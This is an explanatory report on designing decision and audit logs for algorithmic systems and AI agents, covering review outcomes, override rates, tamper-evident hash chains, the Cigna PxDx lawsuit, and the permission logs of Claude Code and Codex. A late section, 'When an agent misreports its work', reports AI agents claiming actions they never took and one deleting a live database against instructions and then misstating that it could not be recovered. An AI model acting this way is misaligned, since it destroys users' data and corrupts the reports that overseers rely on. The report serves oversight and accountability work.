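The format has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements had no free text explaining this. On a stricter reading that Brandes adopted during the work, the number was 24. In one good statement, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use. By contrast, another statement had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. In a third, the platform admitted that the team that made the decision had not known the content's date, and that it had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement.

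The results show that such gaps exist, but not how common they are. The sample had only 25 statements, 23 of them from a single day, while the database held more than 4.7 billion in November 2026. A language model graded the 25 statements and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent human coder. Brandes also looked only at the public versions. The DSA requires the statement sent to the user to explain how to seek redress, so users may have been told even though the database has no field for this.

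The ten questions are a good test of the decision entry, but none of them covers whether anyone carried out the decision. The executed action therefore needs its own entry.

### What software can check

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse:

- *Conformance* means that a record has the required structure, its fields are not empty and its parts agree with each other. Software can check this.
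- *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Further evidence needed" would fit thousands of cases, and it takes a reader to notice.
- *Fidelity* means that the record is true. To test whether the caseworker really looked at the payroll data, the agency needs evidence from outside the record, such as the case software's access log.
- *Merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can describe a bad decision, and makes the mistake easier to find.

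Brandes tested automatic checks on 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one defect. The first check, schema validation, which compares a record with a formal description of its structure, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a compulsory section and none of the other 113. Of those, 60 had an emptied field, 23 lacked a field that their subject area required, and 30 contained a contradiction, such as a rule that cited evidence missing from the record. Three further checks together caught all 113, which was inevitable because Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects. Brandes warns against treating the figures as detection rates for real records.

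Three records show that automated checks can miss serious faults. One omitted the claim, the rule, the reason and the way to challenge the decision, yet it passed schema validation. In another, Brandes rewrote a split vote as unanimous, and the false record passed every check. A third accurately described a decision that misapplied its own rule. It also passed, but a reader could have found the error by applying the rule to the listed evidence. An agency should therefore have software reject incomplete entries, have people read a sample of the rest, and compare some with records that the decision-maker did not write.

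### Tamper evidence

Staff may also change an accurate record later. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. A hash chain helps detect changes that someone makes anyway, because each entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone altered entry 4 in the benefit case from "not done" to "paid", its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 5. The chain takes little computing time. In tests by Wu and colleagues, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds even with 100,000 entries in the chain, and checking all 100,000 took about two-thirds of a second.

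Someone with enough access can still cut off the chain's latest entries, or replace the whole chain along with the software that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the organisation to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside witness, so that a shortened or rewritten chain will no longer match the hash the witness holds.

An unbroken chain also does not prove that the entries are true or complete. Zhao notes that auditors distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record), and that no field can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. If the payment run had written nothing on 5 March, the chain would still pass every check, and the gap would show up only when someone reconciled the log with another record.

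### How much to record, and who may read it

More detail is worthwhile when more is at stake. The Decision Event Schema has three tiers, whose sizes Solozobov has estimated but not measured. The lightest takes 200 to 500 bytes and contains little more than identifiers, the time, the output and whether an override occurred. The middle tier adds the inputs and a shortened account of the logic, and takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. The full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. Solozobov advises at least the middle tier for high-risk systems under the AI Act, and considers full records infeasible above about 100,000 decisions per second. Each event includes its tier, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one.

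A benefits agency with 1,000 recommendations a month would need at most 20 megabytes to store full records, so storage is no reason to keep less. In faster systems, the organisation should not choose the tier from the model's confidence alone, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong recommendation. It should keep the executed action even in the lightest tier. The payment of 5 March looked routine and low-risk until it failed, and entry 4 is only a few dozen words long.

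Too much detail can also hide the important information. The payment run might produce thousands of lines about connections, retries and memory use, and only one that mentions the flag. Janssen predicts that adding more lines to a bare log will help less and less. It is better to keep technical logs elsewhere and refer to them in the entry. Akhtar and Freeman's agents similarly receive only the glossary terms that occur in the case.

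Not everyone needs to see every field. The woman should be able to see what the agency decided, what it did and why. A developer who evaluates the model needs its inputs and output but not her name, and the payments officer doesn't need her payslip. The agency can limit access by storing sensitive items separately, with their own access rules, and keeping only a reference and a hash in the case record.

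Using hashes to protect privacy has drawbacks. Solozobov points out that if the agency deletes the original data, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that two inputs were the same but not to find out what they were. Solozobov recommends encrypting data that auditors may need to read. If each person's data have their own key, the agency can later make the data unreadable by destroying the key, without breaking the chain. A plain hash may also hide very little when there are few possible values. Anyone who obtains the hash of a date of birth can hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which one matches.

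## Recording human review and override

In the benefit case, the caseworker clearly overrode the recommendation and gave a reason. In many other reviews, the outcome is less clear. The reviewer may approve part of a proposal, ask a manager, or leave the case unopened until a deadline passes. If the log offers only "approved" and "rejected", staff or software have to record every case as one of the two, even when neither is accurate.

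### Eight outcomes of a review

A log should keep at least eight outcomes apart. The examples below all start from a recommendation to suspend a benefit.

| Outcome | Example | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The caseworker suspends the benefit as proposed | The version of the proposal she saw |
| Accepted with changes | She suspends only the housing supplement | Both the proposed and the approved action |
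| Rejected | She continues the benefit | The reason, and any action she orders instead |
| Deferred | She waits for a payroll report due next week | Until when, and whether payments continue meanwhile |
| Escalated | She passes the case to a manager | To whom, and the manager's own outcome |
| No response | Nobody has opened the case yet | When it arrived and who should review it |
| Time-out default | Nobody opens it for ten days, so software suspends the benefit | The rule that set the default |
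| Bypassed in an emergency | An official stops a payment at once because a thief may control the account | Who bypassed the review, why, and when the later review took place |

A case can have more than one review outcome. If a caseworker defers a case on Monday and rejects the recommendation on Friday, the log should keep both entries, but statistics should count only the last. The log should also distinguish a reviewer's failure to respond from a claimant's. For example, HMRC gave claimants one month to provide evidence, but a missed deadline did not show whether an official had looked at the case.

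Merging outcomes distorts the override rate, the share of reviewed recommendations that the reviewer changed or rejected. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations in a month. Reviewers accept 540, accept 24 with changes, reject 36, defer 60 and escalate 20. Another 100 are still waiting, 210 take effect through a time-out, and officials bypass review in 10 emergencies. Reviewers have settled 600 cases and overridden the model in 60, so the override rate is 10%. If the software logs time-outs as acceptances, the rate falls to 60 in 810, or 7.4%. A manager who counts only outright rejections and divides by all 1,000 gets 3.6%. About a fifth of the recommendations took effect without anyone reading them, and none of these rates measures that.

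### What to record about each review

An outcome alone doesn't show how the reviewer reached it. For the caseworker's override of 4 March, the agency could add these details, which are again invented:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What she saw | Score 81 and "suspend" on the first screen; payroll history opened at 11:34 | A document she never opened cannot have informed her decision |
| When | Case opened 11:31, decision 11:40 | The order of events |
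| First view | None recorded, because the score was visible from the start | Whether the recommendation changed her mind |
| Time spent | Six minutes of activity | Whether she could have read the file |
| Authority | May continue a benefit without a manager's approval | Whether she was free to disagree |
| Reason | Code "missing data has another explanation", with a comment | What to correct, and what to tell the claimant |
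| Action approved | Pay 640 euros on 5 March; request a payslip by 18 March | Comparison with the executed action |

The first view would be the hardest field for most systems to record. The software has to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision, then show it and let her change her mind. If she switches from "continue" to "suspend" after seeing the recommendation, the agency has good evidence that the model influenced her, whereas the model probably did not influence her if she enters "suspend" both times. This takes longer than an ordinary review, so an agency might do it for one case in twenty, chosen at random.

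The time a reviewer spends on a case is easy to log but can be misleading. A screen may stay open for half an hour while the reviewer is at lunch, and an expert can settle a simple case in seconds. Very short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a ten-page file in two seconds. A record of when the reviewer opened each document is better evidence than the total time.

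The record of an approval needs to include the details of the approved action, because the proposal may change afterwards. If a caseworker approves a suspension from 5 April and someone then edits the start date to 5 March, her approval should no longer count. Software can enforce this by storing a hash of the proposal she saw and refusing to act on any other version. The same problem arises when an AI agent asks its user to approve a command.

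### Reason codes and free text

A reason code is a fixed category that a reviewer selects from a list. Reason codes make it possible to count reasons across many cases, so the list should separate reasons that call for different responses. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard for decision support in clinical software, includes two sample reasons for overriding a warning, "Patient refused" and "Contraindicated". A patient may refuse treatment even when the advice is medically correct. "Contraindicated" means the treatment could harm this patient, so the developers should find out why the software suggested it.

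For a benefits agency, a workable list might be:

- The data were wrong or out of date.
- Missing data has another explanation.
- The reviewer knows something the model was not given.
- The model or rule drew the wrong conclusion from correct data.
- The recommendation is right, but the law or a policy requires something else.
- The recommendation is right, but staff cannot carry it out now.
- Other, with a compulsory comment.

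The list of reason codes should be short enough to read each time, and the software should not preselect an item, or many reviewers will leave it selected. Before using the list, the agency can ask two reviewers to code the same 50 past cases separately. If they often choose different codes, the definitions overlap. A growing share of "other" suggests that a category is missing. When the agency changes the list, it should record the version, because a drop in the use of one code may only mean that staff now have a better one.

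Free text is still necessary because no list of codes can cover every case. The code "missing data has another explanation" does not identify the employer who reports late. If forty comments in a month name the same employer, the agency can ask that employer for its reports and avoid similar weak recommendations the next month. Comments also help when a claimant challenges a decision, because a category rarely explains enough about the claimant's own case. But comments are slow to write, hard to count and likely to contain personal data, and reviewers who must write one every time may paste the same sentence. A reasonable compromise is to require a code for every override and a comment when the code leaves out the deciding fact.

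### The CDS Hooks feedback interface

Health care already has a published format for sending such outcomes back to whoever runs the model. In CDS Hooks, a hospital's record software calls a decision-support service at set moments, known as hooks, such as when a doctor opens a chart or signs an order. The service replies with cards, which may contain information, a suggestion that the doctor can accept, or a link. The hospital's software can then report what the doctor did with a card. In the current version, 2.0.1, each report has these fields:

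| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `card` | Yes | The identifier of the card |
| `outcome` | Yes | "accepted" or "overridden" |
| `acceptedSuggestions` | If accepted | The identifier of each suggestion the doctor accepted |
| `overrideReason` | No | A `reason` code from the list on the card, a free-text `userComment`, or both |
| `outcomeTimestamp` | Yes | When the doctor acted on the card, in Coordinated Universal Time |

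The card's identifier works as a correlation identifier if the service has stored the card's patient and model version, since the report contains neither. The report also omits who the doctor was and when the card appeared, so the service cannot tell from it how long she considered the card. If a doctor accepts a suggested antibiotic and then halves the dose, the report records only the acceptance, because the format has no field for changes.

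If a doctor does not interact with a card, the hospital's software sends the service no feedback, partly because she may still act on the card later. Suppose a service returns 1,000 cards and receives reports of 100 acceptances and 150 overrides. The override rate is 60% of the reported cards but 15% of all the cards. The reports don't show how many of the other 750 cards doctors ignored, because hospitals do not have to display every card and some software may not send feedback at all. HL7 only recommends that software be able to send it.

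The feedback format also misses some compliance. An "accepted" report must identify a suggestion, and some cards contain only a warning. If a doctor reads such a warning and cancels the dangerous order, the hospital cannot report an acceptance, though it could have reported an override if she had dismissed the warning. Feedback alone might therefore suggest that nobody ever heeds a service's warnings. The standard also lets a service return "system actions", which hospital software may apply without asking anyone. The feedback format does not cover these because they do not belong to a card.

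The other gap, which also exists in the feedback data under the US rule HTI-1, is between acceptance and treatment. The interface reports only the doctor's response on the screen and has no field for whether the patient received the treatment, although HL7 describes it as the way services "learn the outcomes of their recommendations". The hospital can close this gap by storing the card's identifier with the order and linking the order to the nurse's entry that the patient received the dose. It can close the first gap by logging in its own software when each card appeared and when it disappeared without a response.

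The next version may not help much, because HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, part of a working draft of version 3.0.0, still lists only two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden". The draft does state explicitly that an override reason must contain a code, a comment or both.

### Evidence on how reviewers respond

Experiments can measure automation bias directly because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and access to ChatGPT's advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was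 small and used written cases, but it suggests that training alone does not remove automation bias.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 82% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so about 46% of the time, and inexperienced radiologists about 20%. An ordinary log would record these mistakes as accepted suggestions.

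Override logs from real care are harder to interpret. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 prescription alerts, of which doctors overrode 82,889 (52.6%). The researchers checked a sample of overrides against patients' charts and judged about half appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related dosing alerts at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the researchers judged 92% of the sampled allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney-related ones. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

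Two older examples from public services show rates at the other extreme. RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009, estimates the risk that a prisoner will be violent or reoffend. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with its result in 3.2% of cases. In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile the software assigned but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Panoptykon attributed this partly to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

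### Good model or inattentive reviewer?

Panoptykon's explanation is plausible, but the 0.58% override rate does not prove it. If the profiles had nearly always been right, careful clerks would rarely have changed them either.

The override rate depends on three things. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of correct ones that she overrides by mistake. The override rate is then *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and very different values can produce the same result:

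| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good model, attentive reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 36 | 40 |
| Correct ones overridden | 4 | 0 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes after review | 8 | 160 |

The simplest way to distinguish these situations is to have a second person review a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the recommendation or the original reviewer's decision. In a sample of 100 from the 960 recommendations each original reviewer accepted, a reliable second reviewer would find, on average, fewer than one mistake in the first situation and about 17 in the second.

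An agency can also insert test cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong. Of 50 such cases, the attentive reviewer would override about 45 and the inattentive one about 10. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. The payment software has to reject every test case, or the test might stop somebody's benefit.

Other evidence is easier to collect but less conclusive. If reviewers approve most cases without opening the file, a low override rate deserves little trust. If a faulty data feed doubles the number of wrong recommendations one week and overrides do not increase, the reviewers are probably not checking that data. Comparing reviewers' first views with their final decisions shows how often they abandon their own judgement, though doing so is sometimes right. Cases that the agency later reversed also help, but they come mostly from people who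 complained.

### Explanations only for disagreement

Some systems make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend next steps in immigration enforcement. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. An official who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons. To accept one, the official clicked one button and confirmed that other Home Office systems were up to date. The Home Office said that IPIC applied rules to help staff prioritise their work, and that a caseworker considered each recommendation on its merits.

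Requiring reviewers to explain why they disagree with a recommendation can help prevent overrides based on prejudice or carelessness, and it gives developers information they need to improve the tool. But it also means that an official with a long queue saves several minutes by agreeing. Officials will then accept some doubtful recommendations to avoid writing an explanation, and the resulting low override rate will make the tool look better than it is.

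The log also ends up with reasons only for overrides. If an official accepts a recommendation to pursue the wrong person, an investigator can see that the official clicked to accept it, but not which facts the official relied on. CDS Hooks lets doctors override without giving a reason, but it too has a field for why a doctor overrode a card and none for why she accepted it.

Accepting a recommendation should take about the same effort as overriding it. For example, reviewers could select the main fact behind every decision, and write a fuller explanation for all overrides and a random one in twenty acceptances. With 1,000 acceptances a month, that means 50 extra explanations. The software should choose which acceptances need an explanation only after the reviewer has committed to a decision, or she may change her answer to avoid the form. IPIC's confirmation about updating other systems is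 a sensible reminder, but an entry from the other system would be better evidence that the update happened.

### Batch approvals and the PxDx lawsuit

A log can also contain a complete entry for every case even if nobody considered the cases individually. A dispute about Cigna, a large US health insurer, centres on this problem. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna, under its policies, considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is not, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, who can sign a denial.

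In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

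Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says the process speeds up approvals, and that medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It also says the letters to patients give specific reasons and explain how to appeal. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement in which Cigna says that the review happens after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

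The disagreement is largely about what the doctors saw, how long they looked and whether they exercised any judgement. The published documents leave even simpler facts unclear. ProPublica describes a company spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx" that lists the number of cases each medical director handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. If the spreadsheet had separate columns for denials the doctors signed and denials they refused to sign, nobody would have to rely on former employees to interpret it.

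Six patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Federal judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss on 31 March 2025. He found that three lacked standing, because a Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that the company had not denied their claims through PxDx and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can rarely check such a statement, since the insurer holds the records of how it processed each claim. The judge also dismissed the demand for the unpaid benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he found none of the six had alleged enough facts to support it.

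But the judge let the other three pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests, and let two of them also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. In a passage that Hilton quotes, the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage he was assessing whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and he made no finding about how the doctors had worked.

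One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, with further arguments until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

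Whatever the court decides, other organisations can avoid this kind of dispute by logging each batch approval as a single entry. When a reviewer selects 50 cases and clicks once, the software should record one approval with the number of cases, how long the list was on the screen and which files the reviewer opened. Each case can then link to this entry. If the software instead records 50 separate approvals, an auditor may still notice that they share a timestamp, but a person who requests her own file will see only one and may reasonably think that a doctor considered her claim.

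Batch approval can be defensible for simple cases, such as exact duplicates of a claim that the insurer has already paid. The organisation should then describe the step as approval of a rule or a list, and check a sample of the cases individually. It shouldn't rely on appeals to find mistakes. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A doctor in Maryland appealed one such denial, of his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

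### How record-keeping changes reviewers' behaviour

Staff know that detailed review logs also record how they work. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about their organisations' records. Some respondents described colleagues falsifying entries. The researchers use "accountability capture" to mean the way an organisation's work changes when it has to produce records for accountability.

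Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Twenty-two had seen employees change their behaviour, often by documenting their work more carefully. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and some described colleagues as less active, less focused or depressed. Forty-seven said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and only 18 saw possible reuse of the data as a concern.

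The researchers recruited respondents from 21 countries through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. The respondents described records of all kinds, not only override logs, and the researchers did not check their answers against the organisations' data. The survey therefore shows that these reactions occur but is a poor guide to how common they are among caseworkers or doctors.

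A reviewer who expects her manager to use the log against her can protect herself in ways that make it less accurate. If the manager dislikes overrides, she can agree with the model. If he suspects her of rubber-stamping, she can override a few harmless recommendations or leave each file open for three minutes. She can also choose the reason code that leads to the fewest questions. Speed targets can have a similar effect. ProPublica reports that Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and a doctor with such a scorecard has little reason to open a file.

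A complete ban on using override logs in disciplinary cases would go too far. If a reviewer approves hundreds of suspensions without opening a file, or overrides the model only for claimants of one nationality, the organisation has to be able to prove it and act. The claimants' interests matter at least as much as the reviewer's. But it can keep such investigations separate from routine monitoring:

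- Managers see figures for whole teams, and the log identifies reviewers by pseudonyms. A different department holds the key.
- Nobody sets a target for the override rate or links it to pay.
- An investigator who wants a reviewer's name has to write down a specific suspicion first, and the log records this access too.
- The investigator reads the cases before anyone draws a conclusion from the statistics.
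- The reviewer can see her own entries and add an explanation, but not change them.

A reviewer's override rate is unreliable when it is based on few cases. If 5% of recommendations should be overridden, a fully attentive reviewer who handles 40 cases has about a 13% chance of having none to override. In a team of 30 such reviewers, about four would have an override rate of zero.

Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies restricting the use of such records for worker surveillance, and regularly check that the records still describe the work properly. Reviewers can help with that check by reporting problems the agency could not find in the log, such as "deferred" becoming the usual code for cases they have no time to read. They are more likely to report this if they do not expect to be punished.

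## Recording what AI agents do

A caseworker reviews one recommendation at a time, and another system then pays or withholds the money. An AI agent may go through the same steps hundreds of times in an afternoon, because it carries out a task as a long series of small actions. The agent's language model only produces text. It affects anything else through tools, which are functions that other software provides for tasks such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email.

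*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses tools. The host software, which runs the agent, gives the model a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. A rule or a person may have to permit the call before the host executes it. An executed call usually changes a system outside the agent. The host returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

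Each step can leave its own record:

| Step | Corresponds to | Example | Who can record it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | Recommendation | Email a contract to a client | The host software, from the model's raw output |
| Permission | Decision | The user clicks "Yes" | The software that asked the user |
| Reported result | Evidence of the executed action | The email tool returns "success" | The host software |
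| Confirmed change | Executed action and, sometimes, effect | The message leaves the company | The mail gateway, which passes on all outgoing email |

The reported result and the confirmed change can differ in both directions. An email tool may return "success" as soon as the message enters a queue, even if the gateway blocks it a minute later. The tool may also report an error after the message has gone out, if a response to the tool gets lost.

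### How Claude Code logs a tool call

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files, runs commands on a developer's computer and can use outside services. Anthropic's monitoring guide lists the events Claude Code can export to a log the customer controls. The customer has to turn the export on. Individual developers can then switch it off, leaving the log incomplete, unless an administrator locks the setting.

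Two kinds of event matter most here. A `tool_decision` event records that a rule or a person accepted or rejected a call. A `tool_result` event records that the tool ran, whether it succeeded and how long it took. Both contain the same `tool_use_id`, a correlation identifier for that one call. A broader identifier, `prompt.id`, groups everything that followed from one instruction by the user. An invented session might look like this:

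| Time | Event | `tool_use_id` | Outcome | Source of the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | `tool_decision` | A1 | Accept | `config` |
| 14:02:06 | `tool_result` | A1 | Success | `config` |
| 14:02:31 | `tool_decision` | A2 | Reject | `user_reject` |
| 14:02:58 | `tool_decision` | A3 | Accept | `user_temporary` |
| 14:03:01 | `tool_result` | A3 | Failure | `user_temporary` |
| 14:03:20 | `tool_decision` | A4 | Accept | `config` |

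Call A1 ran under a rule. The developer rejected A2, so it has no result event, which Claude Code writes only after a tool has run. She approved A3, which ran and failed, though a failed command may still have deleted three of five files before it stopped. A4 had permission but has no result. It may still be running, the program may have crashed, or the event may have been lost on its way to the log, so an analyst should count A4 as unknown. An analyst can conclude from a missing result that a call did not run only if the log also contains the rejection.

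By default, this log doesn't show what the four commands were. Claude Code leaves out the arguments because they can contain sensitive material, so a command that lists a folder and one that deletes it both appear as "Bash", the tool that runs commands. It also replaces the names of outside tools that the customer has connected with `mcp_tool`. The `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` setting adds these details, including the text of rejected commands.

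Claude Code has no separate event for a proposed tool call. It can log the text of the model's replies, but that event omits the tool calls. To record the exact proposal, a customer has to log the model's full responses, which requires another setting.

The exact proposal can matter because its arguments may change before execution. In Claude Code, the person or program that grants permission can rewrite them. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder of old reports, and the company's script for checking commands changes the command to move the folder into an archive instead. The decision event and the result event may then show different commands, and someone who reads only the decision event might conclude that the reports are gone.

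### Rules, people and failed requests

The `source` field records where a permission came from:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `config` | A rule, a setting or an earlier approval decided without asking anyone |
| `hook` | A script attached to Claude Code decided |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved the call once, or approved such access for the session |
| `user_permanent` | The user approved the call and asked not to be asked again |
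| `user_reject` | The user answered "No" |
| `user_abort` | The user closed the question without answering |

This is more informative than a plain "approved", but the values do not mean the same thing in every session. Suppose a developer permanently approves a command that runs tests, and the agent then uses it 40 times. In an ordinary interactive session, the log correctly shows one `user_permanent` event and 39 `config` events. In a session that runs without a terminal user, or inside another program through Anthropic's software kit, all 40 events show `user_permanent`, so a manager who counted them would attribute 39 choices to the developer that she never made. These two kinds of session also log `user_reject` when a saved rule blocks a call.

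Older versions could also record a choice that nobody had made. In some sessions, Claude Code passes each permission request to a program that is supposed to ask a person or decide for itself. This program can return an invalid answer, or the connection can close while the request is pending. Until version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged such failures as `user_reject`. The log correctly showed that the command was not permitted, but an investigator would have thought that a person had rejected it.

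Since that version, failed requests have been logged as `config`, the value that also covers rules. They are no longer recorded as human rejections, but a technical fault now looks like company policy. A separate value, such as `request_failed`, would avoid both mistakes. The change also lowers the number of recorded rejections. If people reject 60 calls a month and another 20 requests fail, the number falls from 80 to 60 after the upgrade, even though people's behavior hasn't changed. Anyone who compares months therefore needs to know which version wrote each event.

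### Codex and OpenTelemetry

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also logs permission and result separately. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a `codex.tool_decision` event records whether a call was approved or denied and whether that decision came from the configuration or the user. A `codex.tool_result` event records the call's duration, whether it succeeded and a snippet of the output. Codex does not export these events by default. Even with export turned on, they may not reach the customer's log server, because Codex also runs without network access by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* adds that Codex sends events in batches and sends any remaining ones when it shuts down. A crash could therefore lose the last few events, which may be the ones an investigator most wants.

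Codex can also have a second AI agent review requests instead of the user. This reviewer sees only calls that already need approval, such as a command that would write outside the project folder. If the reviewer times out, the call does not go ahead. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), a March change to Codex's code, gives the reviewer's approvals their own source value, `automated_reviewer`. Without it, a log might show these approvals as coming from a person or a fixed rule. A company that promises customers human approval needs to be able to distinguish human approvals from the others.

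OpenAI (2026) also describes how its own security staff use Codex logs. Security software on employees' computers raises an alert when, for example, a process starts or a file changes in a suspicious way. The alert shows what happened but usually not why. Another AI agent then reads the Codex logs for the original request, the approvals and the tool results, and gives the security team an analysis. This method combines records from two different systems, as a sound investigation should. But nobody would compare the records if Codex did something that didn't trigger an alert, so the method can't replace regular reconciliation.

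Companies that build their own agents may instead follow OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a record for each tool execution, which must name the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. The tool's name and the call identifier are recommended, while the arguments and the result are optional because they may be sensitive. The record has no field for who permitted the call. These conventions are still in development, and according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they now have their own repository.

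| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Own event | Own event | No field |
| Who or what permitted it | Six source values | Configuration, user or automated reviewer | No field |
| Result | Own event if the tool ran | Own event | Error type; output optional |
| Confirmed change outside | Only an identifier for some code changes | Not in the listed events | No field |

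An agency could follow the OpenTelemetry conventions exactly and still have no record of whether anyone approved a payment its agent made. To record approvals, the agency can add its own field or log a separate decision event with the same call identifier.

### When an agent misreports its work

Users rarely read these events and instead read the model's final message, such as "I've fixed the bug and all tests pass". The model writes this message the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the message matches the tool results.

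In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often described actions it had not taken. The model had no tool for running code in those tests, but it claimed to have run programs, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Such false claims can be caught by checking a log of tool calls, which would show no matching call.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He posted that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes, and had then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that he could recover in minutes. A tool log would have shown the deletion, but perhaps not that the agent was wrong about the backups, because that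 depended on the state of a system outside the log.

Both cases show why the model's summary should not serve as the record of its actions, though neither shows how often current agents make such mistakes. An organisation can have ordinary software build the list of completed actions from the result events and display it next to the model's message. It should also keep the message, because a user who acted on a false statement in it may later need to prove what it contained.

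### One claim about emails and three logs

The host software's log is better evidence than the model's summary, but the company that runs the agent usually controls both. Zhao examines what this means for the common claim that "a person approves every external email", using a teaching case with invented records.

A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside. The firm's original claim about these emails is hard to check because it gives no period and does not define approval. Zhao's method requires four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The revised claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's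 hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out.

Three logs bear on this claim. The agent writes the first. The authorisation server, a separate system that issues grants, writes the second, and the mail gateway writes the third. The possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". Zhao goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
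|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step but allow email to any address | Undecidable for March, since settings do not record any emails |
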